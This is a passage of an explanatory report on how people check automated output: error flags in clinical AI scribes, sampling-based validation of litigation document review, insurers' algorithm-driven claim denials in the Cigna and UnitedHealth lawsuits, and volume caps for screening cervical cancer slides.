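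However, an automated check of the edited summaries found that omissions fell by a similar amount with and without the highlights. Clinicians also corrected flagged fabrications about as often as unflagged ones. The software drew attention to more errors, but the study gives no evidence that the finished summaries were better.

Each flag also takes time to resolve, and about four in ten flags were wrong in both the radiology test and the cardiology study. Reviewers may come to accept flags without checking them. In the audit of three scribes, two clinicians judged 46 suspected errors and accepted 45 as real, including all 13 that the AI panel had rejected. Fox and colleagues say they can't tell whether nearly all the flags were right or the clinicians tended to agree with whatever they were asked to check.

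The experiments do not show how often a model checking a draft makes the same mistake as the model that wrote it. Researchers deliberately created the errors in the radiology test and the test of AI checkers, so they were not necessarily errors a model would make when writing. If two models have learned to treat the same things as important in a consultation, the checker may approve a draft despite what the writer left out. Bedi and colleagues simulated a related problem by adding errors to their answer key that matched the checker's own mistakes. They had set the software to leave a fabrication unflagged in at most 15% of documents, but the share rose to 27% for discharge summaries.

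Two models from different companies would probably miss fewer of the same errors, but they might still work from the same transcript. If the speech recognition software transcribes "no allergy to penicillin" as "an allergy to penicillin", the note will match the transcript, and only the recording or someone who was in the room can show that both are wrong.

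## How is document review in litigation paced and checked, and does sampling replace reading?

Lawyers in large cases rarely read every document before they hand a collection over. Software sets most of it aside, and lawyers read a random sample of the rejected documents to estimate how many relevant ones they have missed. Sampling takes little time and gives a fairly precise estimate, but it doesn't find the missing documents, and it is only as reliable as the people who judge the sample. The usual sample also leaves out documents that a reviewer opened and wrongly rejected, an error that a high volume target could make more common.

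### Who sets the pace

Lawyers answering a discovery request have to find the relevant ("responsive") documents and withhold any that are privileged, mainly confidential exchanges between client and lawyer about legal advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a 2012 survey in which review made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. Three of the five researchers work at Relativity, which sells review software.

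Few courts or companies publish how fast reviewers work. Ahmadia and colleagues point to *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020), in which lawyers billed 3,620.9 hours for two levels of review on a collection of 322,524 documents. If they opened each document once, they averaged 89 an hour, or 40 seconds each. The true rate is uncertain because they may have skipped some documents and read others twice.

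A study that the US law firm Redgrave published in June 2026 implies a slower pace. Its 24 human reviewers spent 1,123 hours on 45,004 documents, according to the legal technology analyst Neil Cameron (Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*). That is about 40 documents an hour, or 90 seconds each, if each document was opened only once. Both averages mix one-line emails with long contracts.

Court deadlines largely determine how fast a team must read. Ahmadia and colleagues describe an imaginary case with a million documents and 90 days to produce the relevant ones. Reading all million at 40 an hour would take 25,000 hours. A reviewer who reads seven hours a day for 64 working days works 448 hours, so the firm needs 56 reviewers. If it hires only 40, each has to read 56 documents an hour, which leaves about 64 seconds per document.

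How clients pay for review can also push the pace up. Suppose a review company charges a client $1 per document and pays its reviewers $36 an hour. At 40 documents an hour, the company spends 90 cents per document on wages and keeps 10 cents. At 60 an hour, it keeps 40 cents. A fixed price per document gives the company a strong reason to set a quota. If the company bills by the hour, the client has a reason to press for speed instead.

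### Human reading as a yardstick

In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, which Ahmadia and colleagues describe, experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents in a collection, but the searches had found about 20%. The study tested searching, so it doesn't show how well people recognise a relevant document when they read it.

Grossman and Cormack compared software with human reading in 2011 and found that human assessors missed between 20% and 75% of relevant documents. Both have developed review software, which gives them an interest in the result. But people also disagree with each other when they aren't being compared with software.

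The most detailed evidence of disagreement comes from a lawsuit over a collapsed Irish insurer, which involved more than 300 million documents. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, followed trained barristers who worked in pairs from the same briefing. To test consistency, the researchers also gave each barrister a tenth of their partner's documents. Partners agreed on 97% of the shared documents in the clearest category and 56% in the worst. An earlier pair of barristers had agreed on 89% in that worst category.

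In five of the reviews, solicitors who knew the case well also checked the shared documents. They disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other, so a quality checker's second opinion did not settle who was right.

Many of the disagreements were large. In one category, 113 of 2,399 documents were marked "strongly agree" by one barrister and "not relevant" by the other. Reviewers also drifted from their instructions. At one point a barrister was still marking 97% of a batch as relevant, while two colleagues with similar batches had dropped to 15% and 3%. Harbison and colleagues saw more drift the longer a review continued, but did not test whether a faster pace made it worse.

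Software that scores 90% against one reader's decisions might therefore score much lower against another's.

### What people still read

In the traditional method, called linear review, people open every document that remains after any keyword or date filter. A senior reviewer typically rereads 5% to 15% of each person's work.

One-time training, or TAR 1.0, was the earliest form of technology-assisted review. Lawyers code a training set, and the software learns which language is associated with relevant documents. Subject experts separately code a random control set, which is not used for training. The team compares the software's predictions with the experts' decisions and adds training documents until the predictions stop improving. The software then ranks the whole collection. People read from the top down to a cut-off and read only samples of the documents below it.

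With continuous learning, or TAR 2.0, the software learns from every review decision. It keeps moving the documents it ranks as most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue, and people read until relevant ones become scarce. The share of relevant documents among those they read therefore falls as the work goes on, from over 90% to under 5% in some of the Irish batches. By the end, reviewers are looking for rare targets, which searchers tend to miss. If a reviewer wrongly marks a relevant document as irrelevant, the software also ranks similar documents lower.

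A language model needs no training set of coded documents. A lawyer writes a prompt that describes what counts as relevant. *Beyond the Bar*, an early test of GPT-4 in a live case, notes that this prompt resembles the written protocol human reviewers already receive. The lawyer tries the prompt on small batches and rewrites it after reading the model's mistakes. People then code a random sample, often about 1,000 documents, without seeing the model's answers. If the two sets of answers match well enough, the model labels the whole collection.

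Under this last method, people have to read only the test documents. They may also read those the model rates as borderline and check some or all of the ones it marks relevant. If they don't, a document can go to the other side without anyone having opened it.

### How an elusion test works

Elusion is the share of relevant documents among those the review has set aside as irrelevant. To estimate it, lawyers draw a random sample from the rejected pile and read it. They can then calculate recall:

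Recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + elusion × documents set aside)

Suppose a review of 100,000 documents marks 12,000 as relevant, with a precision of 85%. It has found 10,200 relevant documents and set 88,000 aside. Lawyers read 1,500 of the 88,000 and find 15 relevant ones, so elusion is 1%. That suggests about 880 missed documents and a recall of 10,200 ÷ 11,080, or 92%.

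A different random sample might have contained ten relevant documents or 20. The table gives the 95% interval, treating the precision figure as exact.

| | Fewest misses | Best estimate | Most misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elusion | 0.56% | 1.0% | 1.65% |
| Relevant documents missed | 490 | 880 | 1,450 |
| Recall | 95% | 92% | 88% |

At 40 documents an hour, reading the sample takes about 38 hours, while reading the whole rejected pile would take 2,200 hours. A lawyer who only needs to know roughly how many relevant documents the review missed is clearly better off reading the sample.

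Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. If the review had marked only 2,000 documents as relevant, 1,700 of them correctly, the same 1% elusion would mean 980 missed relevant documents and a recall of 63%. Ahmadia and colleagues call reading 3% elusion as 97% recall a common error.

Recall estimates are also much less certain when relevant documents are rare. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, 2% of them relevant. A sample of 1,500 rejected documents contains ten relevant ones, which puts recall at about 67%, but the interval runs from 41% to 83%.

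A review may have missed many relevant documents even if a sample of the rejected ones contains none. In that case, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on elusion at three divided by the sample size. If lawyers read 300 of the 88,000 rejected documents and find none relevant, elusion could still be as high as 1%, which again means 880 missed documents.

### What sampling leaves uncertain

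An elusion test counts missed documents but doesn't measure their importance. The 880 might all be copies of a meeting invitation, or one might be the email that decides the case. A sample of 1,500 has a 1.7% chance of including that email. If the 15 relevant documents lawyers found in the sample are all trivial, most of the other misses probably are too, but the sample could easily miss a single important one. In *BCBSM v. Walgreen* (2023), a federal court adopted a worksheet with questions about the importance of missed documents as well as their number.

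Sampling is even less suitable for privilege review, because one disclosed email can reveal a client's legal strategy to its opponent. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) discusses tools that predict which documents are privileged, and advises the supervising lawyer to understand how the tool works and what its limitations are.

The result also depends on whether the people reading the sample recognise relevant documents. In the example, each sampled document represents about 59 in the rejected pile. If the readers spotted only half of the relevant documents in the sample, the true elusion is 2%, the review missed 1,760 documents, and recall is 85% instead of 92%. The interval in the table doesn't account for such errors. Only about one document in 100 is relevant, so the low-prevalence effect could plausibly lead readers to miss some. If hurried readers missed relevant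 documents, the review would look better than it was.

People checking a rejected pile may also have a motive to find few relevant documents, because fewer finds mean a higher recall figure. Harbison and colleagues argue that these checkers, consciously or not, apply a stricter test of relevance than they did in the main review. The researchers calculated recall for six categories in the Irish case, both from elusion tests and from a broader test that also counted relevant documents that reviewers had mislabelled or a rival system had found.

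The original reviewers' elusion test gave a recall 15 to 32 percentage points higher in four of the six categories, about the same in one and lower in the other. Using different reviewers did not reliably help. In a seventh category, which had an ambiguous definition, the two elusion tests put recall at 98% and 100%, because readers could justify rejecting nearly everything. The commercial product was compared with Grossman and Cormack's own system, but that doesn't explain why two tests of the product disagreed.

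Better design can reduce these problems. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single random sample from the whole collection, read by qualified people who don't know how the review classified each document. Because the sample includes documents marked relevant, readers can't assume that every document they see was marked irrelevant. They then recheck any disagreements and log every decision they change.

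### A language model against 24 reviewers

The Redgrave study of June 2026 compared Relativity's language-model tool, aiR for Review, with a human team using continuous learning. Both reviewed the same public archive from the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. To be relevant, a document had to contain evidence about compliance with federal rules, a violation of them or reckless disregard for them; mentioning opioids or sales was not enough. The review company Cimplifi supplied the human team, which did not know it was part of a study, according to the company's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026).

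One of the researchers, Robert Keeling, gives the main results in a post for Relativity (Keeling, in *Results Are In*).

| | Language model | Human team with TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The language model found more of the relevant documents using 98% less of lawyers' time, but the comparison covers only the first pass. Given the recall and precision figures, the model must have marked about 10,000 documents as relevant, against about 5,400 for the human team. If lawyers read all 10,000 at 40 an hour, they would spend another 250 hours, and the saving would fall to 76%. The human team had presumably already read the documents it marked, though another lawyer might check those too.

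All the accuracy figures rest on one expert, who read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 relevant. With so few relevant documents, the model's recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 93%, and the human team's from 53% to 74%. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Cameron reports that Keeling and his colleagues also counted close calls against the AI.

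The expert later re-reviewed 151 documents that he had rejected but the model had marked relevant, this time with the model's reasons in front of him. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had missed at least 12% of the relevant documents in his first reading. Nobody asked him to reconsider the documents he had marked relevant, and no second expert checked whether his changes were right. Cameron sees a risk of automation bias here. Keeling stresses that the expert kept his original decision in most cases, which suggests that he did not simply defer to the model. Ahmadia and colleagues warn more generally that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it classified a document and may lead reviewers to rely on it too much.

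Relativity distributes the study and has a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, it advertises the 98% reduction in hours and calls the work independent. The human team used Relativity software too, but a customer who switches to the language model buys a newer product. The human team's result comes from one group of reviewers on one difficult set of documents. A better-trained or less hurried team might have done better, but the study did not vary the pace.

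For volume targets, the human team's own quality check may matter more than its contest with the AI. The team sampled its rejected pile in the standard way and found no missed documents, which implied a recall of 100%. The expert's sample of the whole collection gave an estimate of 64%. Cameron explains that the standard check can't detect a relevant document that a reviewer has read and wrongly rejected. Harbison and colleagues write that lawyers usually draw the sample for this check, called an elusion sample, only from documents that nobody has reviewed.

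Suppose a team has to double its speed and starts rejecting relevant documents it would otherwise have recognised. The software learns from those mistakes and ranks similar documents lower. The standard test samples only the documents nobody has read and may reveal few errors. An employer relying on that test could conclude that the higher target had done no harm.

### Where language models still struggle

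Keeling and other Redgrave lawyers also tested the tool on documents from a client's closed regulatory case (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*). Two lawyers who had led the original review each recoded half of a 1,600-document sample, and their coding served as the answer key. The paper's final version, in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), reports 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. A draft had reported 89% and 85%.

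Those figures count the model's 368 "borderline" documents as rejected. If the lawyers had accepted them all, recall would have risen to 96.2% and precision would have dropped to 58.4%. Reading them would have been a sensible compromise. At 40 documents an hour, it would have taken about nine hours and found 69 relevant documents that the model had not clearly marked as relevant.

The tool did worse when it had to sort documents by legal issue. One issue covered only the year 2023, but the tool could not see the documents' dates. It found all 17 relevant documents but also wrongly tagged 76 others. On another issue, which depended largely on spreadsheets and charts, it found 13 of the 57 documents that the original reviewers had tagged. The original reviewers made mistakes too. Lawyers rechecked 380 documents on which the tool and the reviewers disagreed about at least one issue. They sided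 fully with the tool on 167 and fully with the reviewers on 126.

The tool ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and current models would probably do better on difficult text. But a stronger model alone won't help if the software doesn't pass it the date, the attached cover page or the ticks in a checklist. Before the test, the researchers removed about 6% of documents because they had no readable text, too little or too much. People would have to review those separately.

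Some practitioners doubt that language models will soon decide which documents to hand over. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) predicted that the models would not substantially replace traditional relevance review that year. The firm's lawyers expected wide use for summaries, timelines and preparing to question witnesses, where nobody has to certify to a court that the output is complete. They were mainly concerned about legal risk, since no court had yet approved the practice, and they wrote before the June study appeared. Reed Smith's *Well, it's Groundhog Day again…*, by contrast, says generative AI is already shifting the work away from document-by-document reading.

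Cameron accepts that language models can apply a complex yes-or-no test, but notes that the June study tested nothing else. Summaries and timelines have no simple answer key, so elusion and recall can't measure their quality. These uses, which Winston & Strawn's lawyers consider safer in court, are therefore harder to check by sampling.

### What Rule 26(g) requires

Lawyers who sign under Rule 26(g) certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry. The inquiry need not be perfect, and how thorough it must be depends partly on the amount of money at stake and the importance of the issues. In *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. HSBC* (2014), the court wrote that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process".

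Federal courts began to accept TAR in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), where Judge Andrew Peck approved it for appropriate cases, provided that lawyers designed a suitable process and tested its quality. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), he called the right to use TAR settled ("black letter") law and declined to hold TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or human reading. Later courts have generally let the side producing the documents choose its method, as long as the process is reasonable.

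Courts have been less definite about what counts as a good result. Keeling and colleagues describe recall of 70% to 75% as commonly acceptable, while Ahmadia and colleagues reject any fixed threshold. In the Uber passenger assault litigation (2024), the court ordered disclosure of recall and prevalence but set no minimum for either. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), one side ran an extra search term on the rejected pile, and the results cast doubt on the elusion test. The parties in the insulin pricing litigation (2025) agreed that TAR needed validation but disagreed about which documents the test should cover.

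Language models have no equivalent of *Da Silva Moore*. At the end of 2025, Winston & Strawn's lawyers found no authority that declared it reasonable to use language models for relevance decisions, and Ahmadia and colleagues still noted the lack of precedent in spring 2026. They argue that the lack of a ruling does not forbid the method, because lawyers can validate it with the same samples and statistics as older forms of TAR. Keeling and colleagues caution that arguing with opponents over an unfamiliar method could, for now, cost more than the method saves.

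Cameron argues that lawyers do not meet their duty under Rule 26(g) by relying on a number that a tool reports about its own work. The human team in the June study followed an accepted procedure and could have reported 100% recall in good faith while leaving out more than a third of the relevant documents. Reading a random sample of the whole collection would have revealed this. A sample of 1,000 documents takes 25 hours to read at 40 documents an hour, and a tighter estimate takes longer. For a margin of five percentage points either way, the sample may need to contain as many as 385 relevant documents. If 11% of the collection is relevant, that means reading up to 3,500 documents, which takes nearly 90 hours.

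## What do the insurance cases show about doctors who approve denials in seconds?

Doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. They could have checked almost none of the claims at that pace, and former employees say they did not see patients' files at all. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, alleges that staff had to keep patients' nursing home stays close to an algorithm's forecast, which would discourage them from overruling it even if they had plenty of time. Neither the Cigna lawsuit nor the UnitedHealth one has reached trial. Both have survived largely because the insurers promised in their own documents that doctors or clinical staff would make the decisions.

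### How a claim becomes a denial

An insurer can review care before it happens (prior authorization), while it continues, or after the bill arrives. Cigna's PxDx system handles bills for care already received. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, investigated it with The Capitol Forum in 2023, using internal company records and interviews with former staff.

Usually, a nurse screens the claim, and then a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, reviews it. Former executives said that denying a claim this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna therefore found that paying for a cheap test was less expensive than denying the claim.

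Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system made claims easier to deny. Cigna drew up a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses. Software compares each bill with the list and turns down those that don't match. A medical director then signs the denials in batches. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received lacked even basic facts such as the patient's gender.

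A 2014 example shows how much Cigna's savings depended on skipping individual review. That year, the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If each review had cost $200, reviewing all of those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save by denying them.

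Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the development of PxDx, defended it to ProPublica, saying that manual review would require many more medical directors and add to the cost of medicine, and that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded care. If the list is nearly always right, reading each claim would change few decisions, but a doctor who signs a batch unread catches none of the list's mistakes, and any patient whose case is an exception has to appeal.

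### What the 1.2 seconds can and can't show

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, about 60,000 a month, and two others rejected more than 80,000 and 63,000. If the 300,000 total covers the same two months, these three accounted for up to 88% of it.

At the average pace, the busiest of the three doctors would have spent about 40 hours on PxDx over the two months, or an hour per working day. So a shortage of time doesn't explain the speed. They worked fast because the process gave them almost nothing to read.

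ProPublica took the 1.2-second average from company documents and does not explain how Cigna calculated it. Doctors probably didn't look at each claim for 1.2 seconds. One former Cigna doctor described approving 50 denials in ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. If opening the list and glancing down it took another 50 seconds, the batch would average 1.2 seconds per claim.

The average could also include a few longer reviews. If the doctors spent 0.2 seconds on each of 99% of the claims, they would have had about 100 seconds for each of the rest. But if a proper review takes five minutes, they could have properly reviewed at most 1,200 claims, or 0.4%, in the 100 hours they spent in total. The table shows how much work longer reviews would require, assuming that a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months.

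| Review time per claim | Total for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 78 |

Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica does not report a quota or a link to pay, but a doctor who reviewed cases carefully would have looked slow on the scorecard.

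Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors refuse payment without examining claims, but declined to give details. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving bills with the correct diagnosis codes. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding. The company describes PxDx as simple matching for low-cost items, not AI.

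That description may well be accurate, but it doesn't show whether anyone checked the result. A fixed list can be wrong about a patient just as a language model can. Cigna's point about harm is better. The review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without a test because of it, though the patient may still receive a bill for several hundred dollars. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approves, so the share it denies is unknown.

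### What appeals reveal about wrong denials

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of the batch denials for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although doctors document a deficiency by testing for it. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid. The second doctor apparently did consult the records but repeated the mistake, so more review time alone would not have been enough in this case.

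Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would stand without anyone looking at them again.

Appeals are also a poor guide to how many denials are wrong. In 2023 the chair of a US House committee asked Cigna for documents about PxDx. According to ProPublica, she said that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that provide Medicare benefits) appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and won about 80% of those appeals. Reviewers thus reversed about 16% of all denials, and nobody re-examined the 80% that patients did not appeal. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 16% to 96%, but some appeals succeed because the patient's doctor sends in new evidence. The upper end is unlikely because patients with strong cases are probably more likely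 to appeal.

The same problem affects the widely repeated claim that UnitedHealth's algorithm has a "90% error rate." Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the figure is the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed (Potter, 2026). According to the lawsuit, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Measuring the error rate would require reading the files for a random sample of all denials, much as lawyers sample the documents a search has rejected.

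### Does pressing the button count as a doctor's decision?

Cigna members sued the insurer in California in 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). According to their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), Cigna's policies promise that medical necessity decisions are made "by a Medical Director". Cigna answered that it keeps this promise because medical directors use the algorithm.

In March 2025 federal judge Dale Drozd found that Cigna's interpretation conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He rejected the view that a decision by an algorithm satisfies the plan "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

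The ruling let some members continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty to run an employer's benefit plan in the members' interests. Some could also continue under California's unfair competition law. Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the members had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he allowed them to try again. He also dismissed three members from the case because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not processed their insurance claims.

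At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. Potter described Cigna as still fighting the case in September 2026.

The judge did not have to decide how long a review should take. A ten-minute review might still break the promise if the doctor only confirmed that the software had run correctly, and a doctor could reasonably decide a simple claim quickly after reading the relevant page. The reasoning also depends on the plan's wording, so an insurer that promised only to apply its published coverage rules would be harder to sue on this ground.

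### When staff have to agree with the algorithm

Families filed *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in Minnesota in November 2023. The case concerns care after a hospital stay. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. After it stopped, his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which forecasts how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. The families' *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the forecast. A news report on internal documents obtained by the health news site STAT, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a target of 3% in 2022, tightened to 1% in 2023, with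 discipline or dismissal for case managers who missed it. One former case manager told STAT that she lost her job for missing the target and for falling behind on the paperwork for her daily caseload. If her account is right, she was under pressure both to follow the forecast and to keep up with her caseload.

One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target would leave almost no discretion if it applied to each patient. It may instead have applied to the average across a caseload. A case manager with 50 such patients could then support ten extra days in total, compared with 30 under the 3% target. If one patient used all ten, any further extension would require another patient to leave early.

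A volume target leaves reviewers less time to notice the software's errors. Extra time would do little to help under an agreement target, which penalises reviewers for correcting the errors they notice. An agreement target also makes a low override rate useless as evidence that the software is accurate, because staff may follow forecasts they know are wrong. Patients' stays will then match the forecasts, making the software look accurate.

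Under Medicare's rules, coverage depends on whether the patient still needs daily skilled care, which a forecast of when similar patients went home does not establish. This weakens the defense an employer could make of such a target, that it keeps decisions consistent. Some reviewers do make good software's results worse, as readers in the German X-ray study did on average when they edited the AI's suggestions, but those suggestions addressed the same question the readers had to answer.

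### UnitedHealth's answer

In its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025), UnitedHealth denies that it disciplined staff who departed from the forecast. In 2023, it told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a fuller account, supported by sworn statements. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve a longer stay but not deny one. If they can't tell whether the care is necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, who decides from the patient's clinical information without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use nH Predict's forecast to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review each case.

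Even if all of this is true, the software could still affect who loses coverage. A patient whose review falls on the forecast discharge date could be denied coverage that day, while another might not face a possible denial for a week. If coordinators must also keep stays close to the forecast, they have a reason to refer patients who exceed it to the medical director. The director could then judge every case independently and still see only cases that the forecast had pre-filtered.

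The *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. But naviHealth took over these reviews in July 2019 and brought its nH Predict software with it, so the figures don't show how much of the increase was due to the software rather than to the new contractor's staff and methods.

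The company's filing also gives rare figures on staffing. naviHealth has about 122 full-time medical directors and about 2,000 coordinators and other reviewers, or about 16 per doctor. The filing does not say how many cases these reviewers refer to the doctors, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the individual review it describes is feasible. If each of the 2,000 referred one case a day, a medical director would have about half an hour per case in an eight-hour day, but only about six minutes if each referred five.

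### What the court has ordered

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two contract claims to continue, since UnitedHealth's coverage documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the families can base their claims on what the insurer promised.

UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The court refused in September 2025, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

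The most useful order for understanding targets is the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 9, 2026). UnitedHealth had offered its criteria for evaluating medical directors but not coordinators, arguing that coordinators cannot deny care. The order calls the documents about coordinators "directly relevant" and requires UnitedHealth to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined them, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program. It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data.

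These records could show whether the 1% target existed in the form the families allege and what happened to staff who missed it, but they may not become public soon. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the families until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set a trial-ready date of December 2027.

The families argue in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for a review process they did not receive. If a court accepts this argument, a member could recover part of the premium without proving that a proper review would have approved the care. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

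### Paying reviewers from the savings

Original Medicare, which the government runs itself, has traditionally required few prior authorizations. Potter puts the number at under 400,000 in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. A pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) added more in January 2026. Under the pilot, private companies use AI to screen requests for treatments such as spinal injections and knee procedures in six states with about 6.4 million beneficiaries. Medicare requires that only a licensed clinician refuse a request.

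Terzo (2026) reports in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* that the companies can earn up to 20% of the savings from care that Medicare doesn't pay for. On a $1,000 injection, that would be as much as $200. This payment rewards denials, whereas a volume target rewards fast decisions, whether they approve or deny care. Even if reviewers spent half an hour on each file, the companies would still earn more from denials.

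The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the pilot in March 2026 and obtained about 1,000 pages. The records showed that two of the companies had refused 5,944 requests in three months, and that one request had waited 83 days for an answer. Terzo does not give the total number of requests, so the refusal rate can't be calculated from these figures. The 83-day wait doesn't show that anyone reviewed the request carefully, since it may have spent nearly all that time in a queue.

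### Do any of the laws define a review?

Older rules set general standards for the quality of a review. California requires insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of a claim. Dave Jones, a former insurance commissioner there, told ProPublica it was hard to imagine that a review lasting a few seconds would comply. Maryland requires the insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible. Its regulator said a medical director who rubber-stamps the output of matching software would struggle to meet that standard.

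Newer state laws are more specific about who decides and how:

| Law | Minimum time | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (2024) | None | A licensed clinician considers the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Arizona HB 2175 (2025) | None | A medical director reviews each denial individually, using independent medical judgment |
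| Texas SB 815 (2025) | None | The reviewer may not let an automated system make any part of a decision to deny |

California's law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is only a list, not AI. Arizona's law is the hardest to reconcile with batch approval because it forbids the medical director from relying solely on a recommendation from any other source, and a doctor who signs 50 denials with one click has not reviewed them individually.

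A minimum time would be easy to enforce but crude. Some claims need only a glance at one page, and a doctor could leave a file open for five minutes while doing something else. Requiring the doctor to open the relevant records would fit the work better, and a regulator could check compliance in the insurer's computer logs. This rule would have exposed PxDx immediately, but it would not have helped van Terheyden on appeal, because the doctor who reviewed his appeal cited his records and still reached the wrong answer. Independent judgment is closest to what patients want from a review, but it is the hardest to detect from logs. A regulator might infer its absence if a doctor never disagreed with the software over thousands of cases, though only after checking how often the software was wrong.

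State laws also leave out many patients. They generally don't bind health plans that large employers fund themselves, and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. Like the families suing UnitedHealth, a patient in one of these plans may have to rely on the terms in the plan's own documents.

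## Do volume caps, planted errors or a different reading order make checking more reliable?

A volume cap can protect accuracy if regulators set it near the pace at which people start to miss things. The US cap for cervical screening is probably too high to protect accuracy on slides that a machine has pre-sorted. Planted errors are a good way to measure what reviewers catch. People agree with an AI less if they make their own judgement before seeing its answer, whether or not the AI is right. When time is fixed, a quick look at everything usually finds more errors than a careful check of a random tenth.

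### The 100-slide cap

In a Pap test, a screener examines a slide of cervical cells under a microscope for cancer or its precursors. Under rules that stem from a 1988 law, a US screener may read at most 100 slides by hand in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work, so someone who screens for four hours may read 50. These rules are the closest precedent for a legal limit on checking AI output, because they also cover slides on which a machine has chosen the cells to look at.

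Gagnon (2012) explains in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* that the laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener based on performance and reassess it every six months. The maximum of 100 slides is based on expert consensus, according to Gutierrez (2016) in *Cytology Workload Issues*. It allows 4.8 minutes per slide.

In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an imaging system that picks out 22 small fields on each slide. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in them, the slide is recorded as negative. Otherwise the screener reads the whole slide. The FDA counts a slide as half a slide if the screener looks only at the fields, and as one and a half if the screener also reads the whole slide. A screener who never needs to read a whole slide can therefore pass 200 slides a day.

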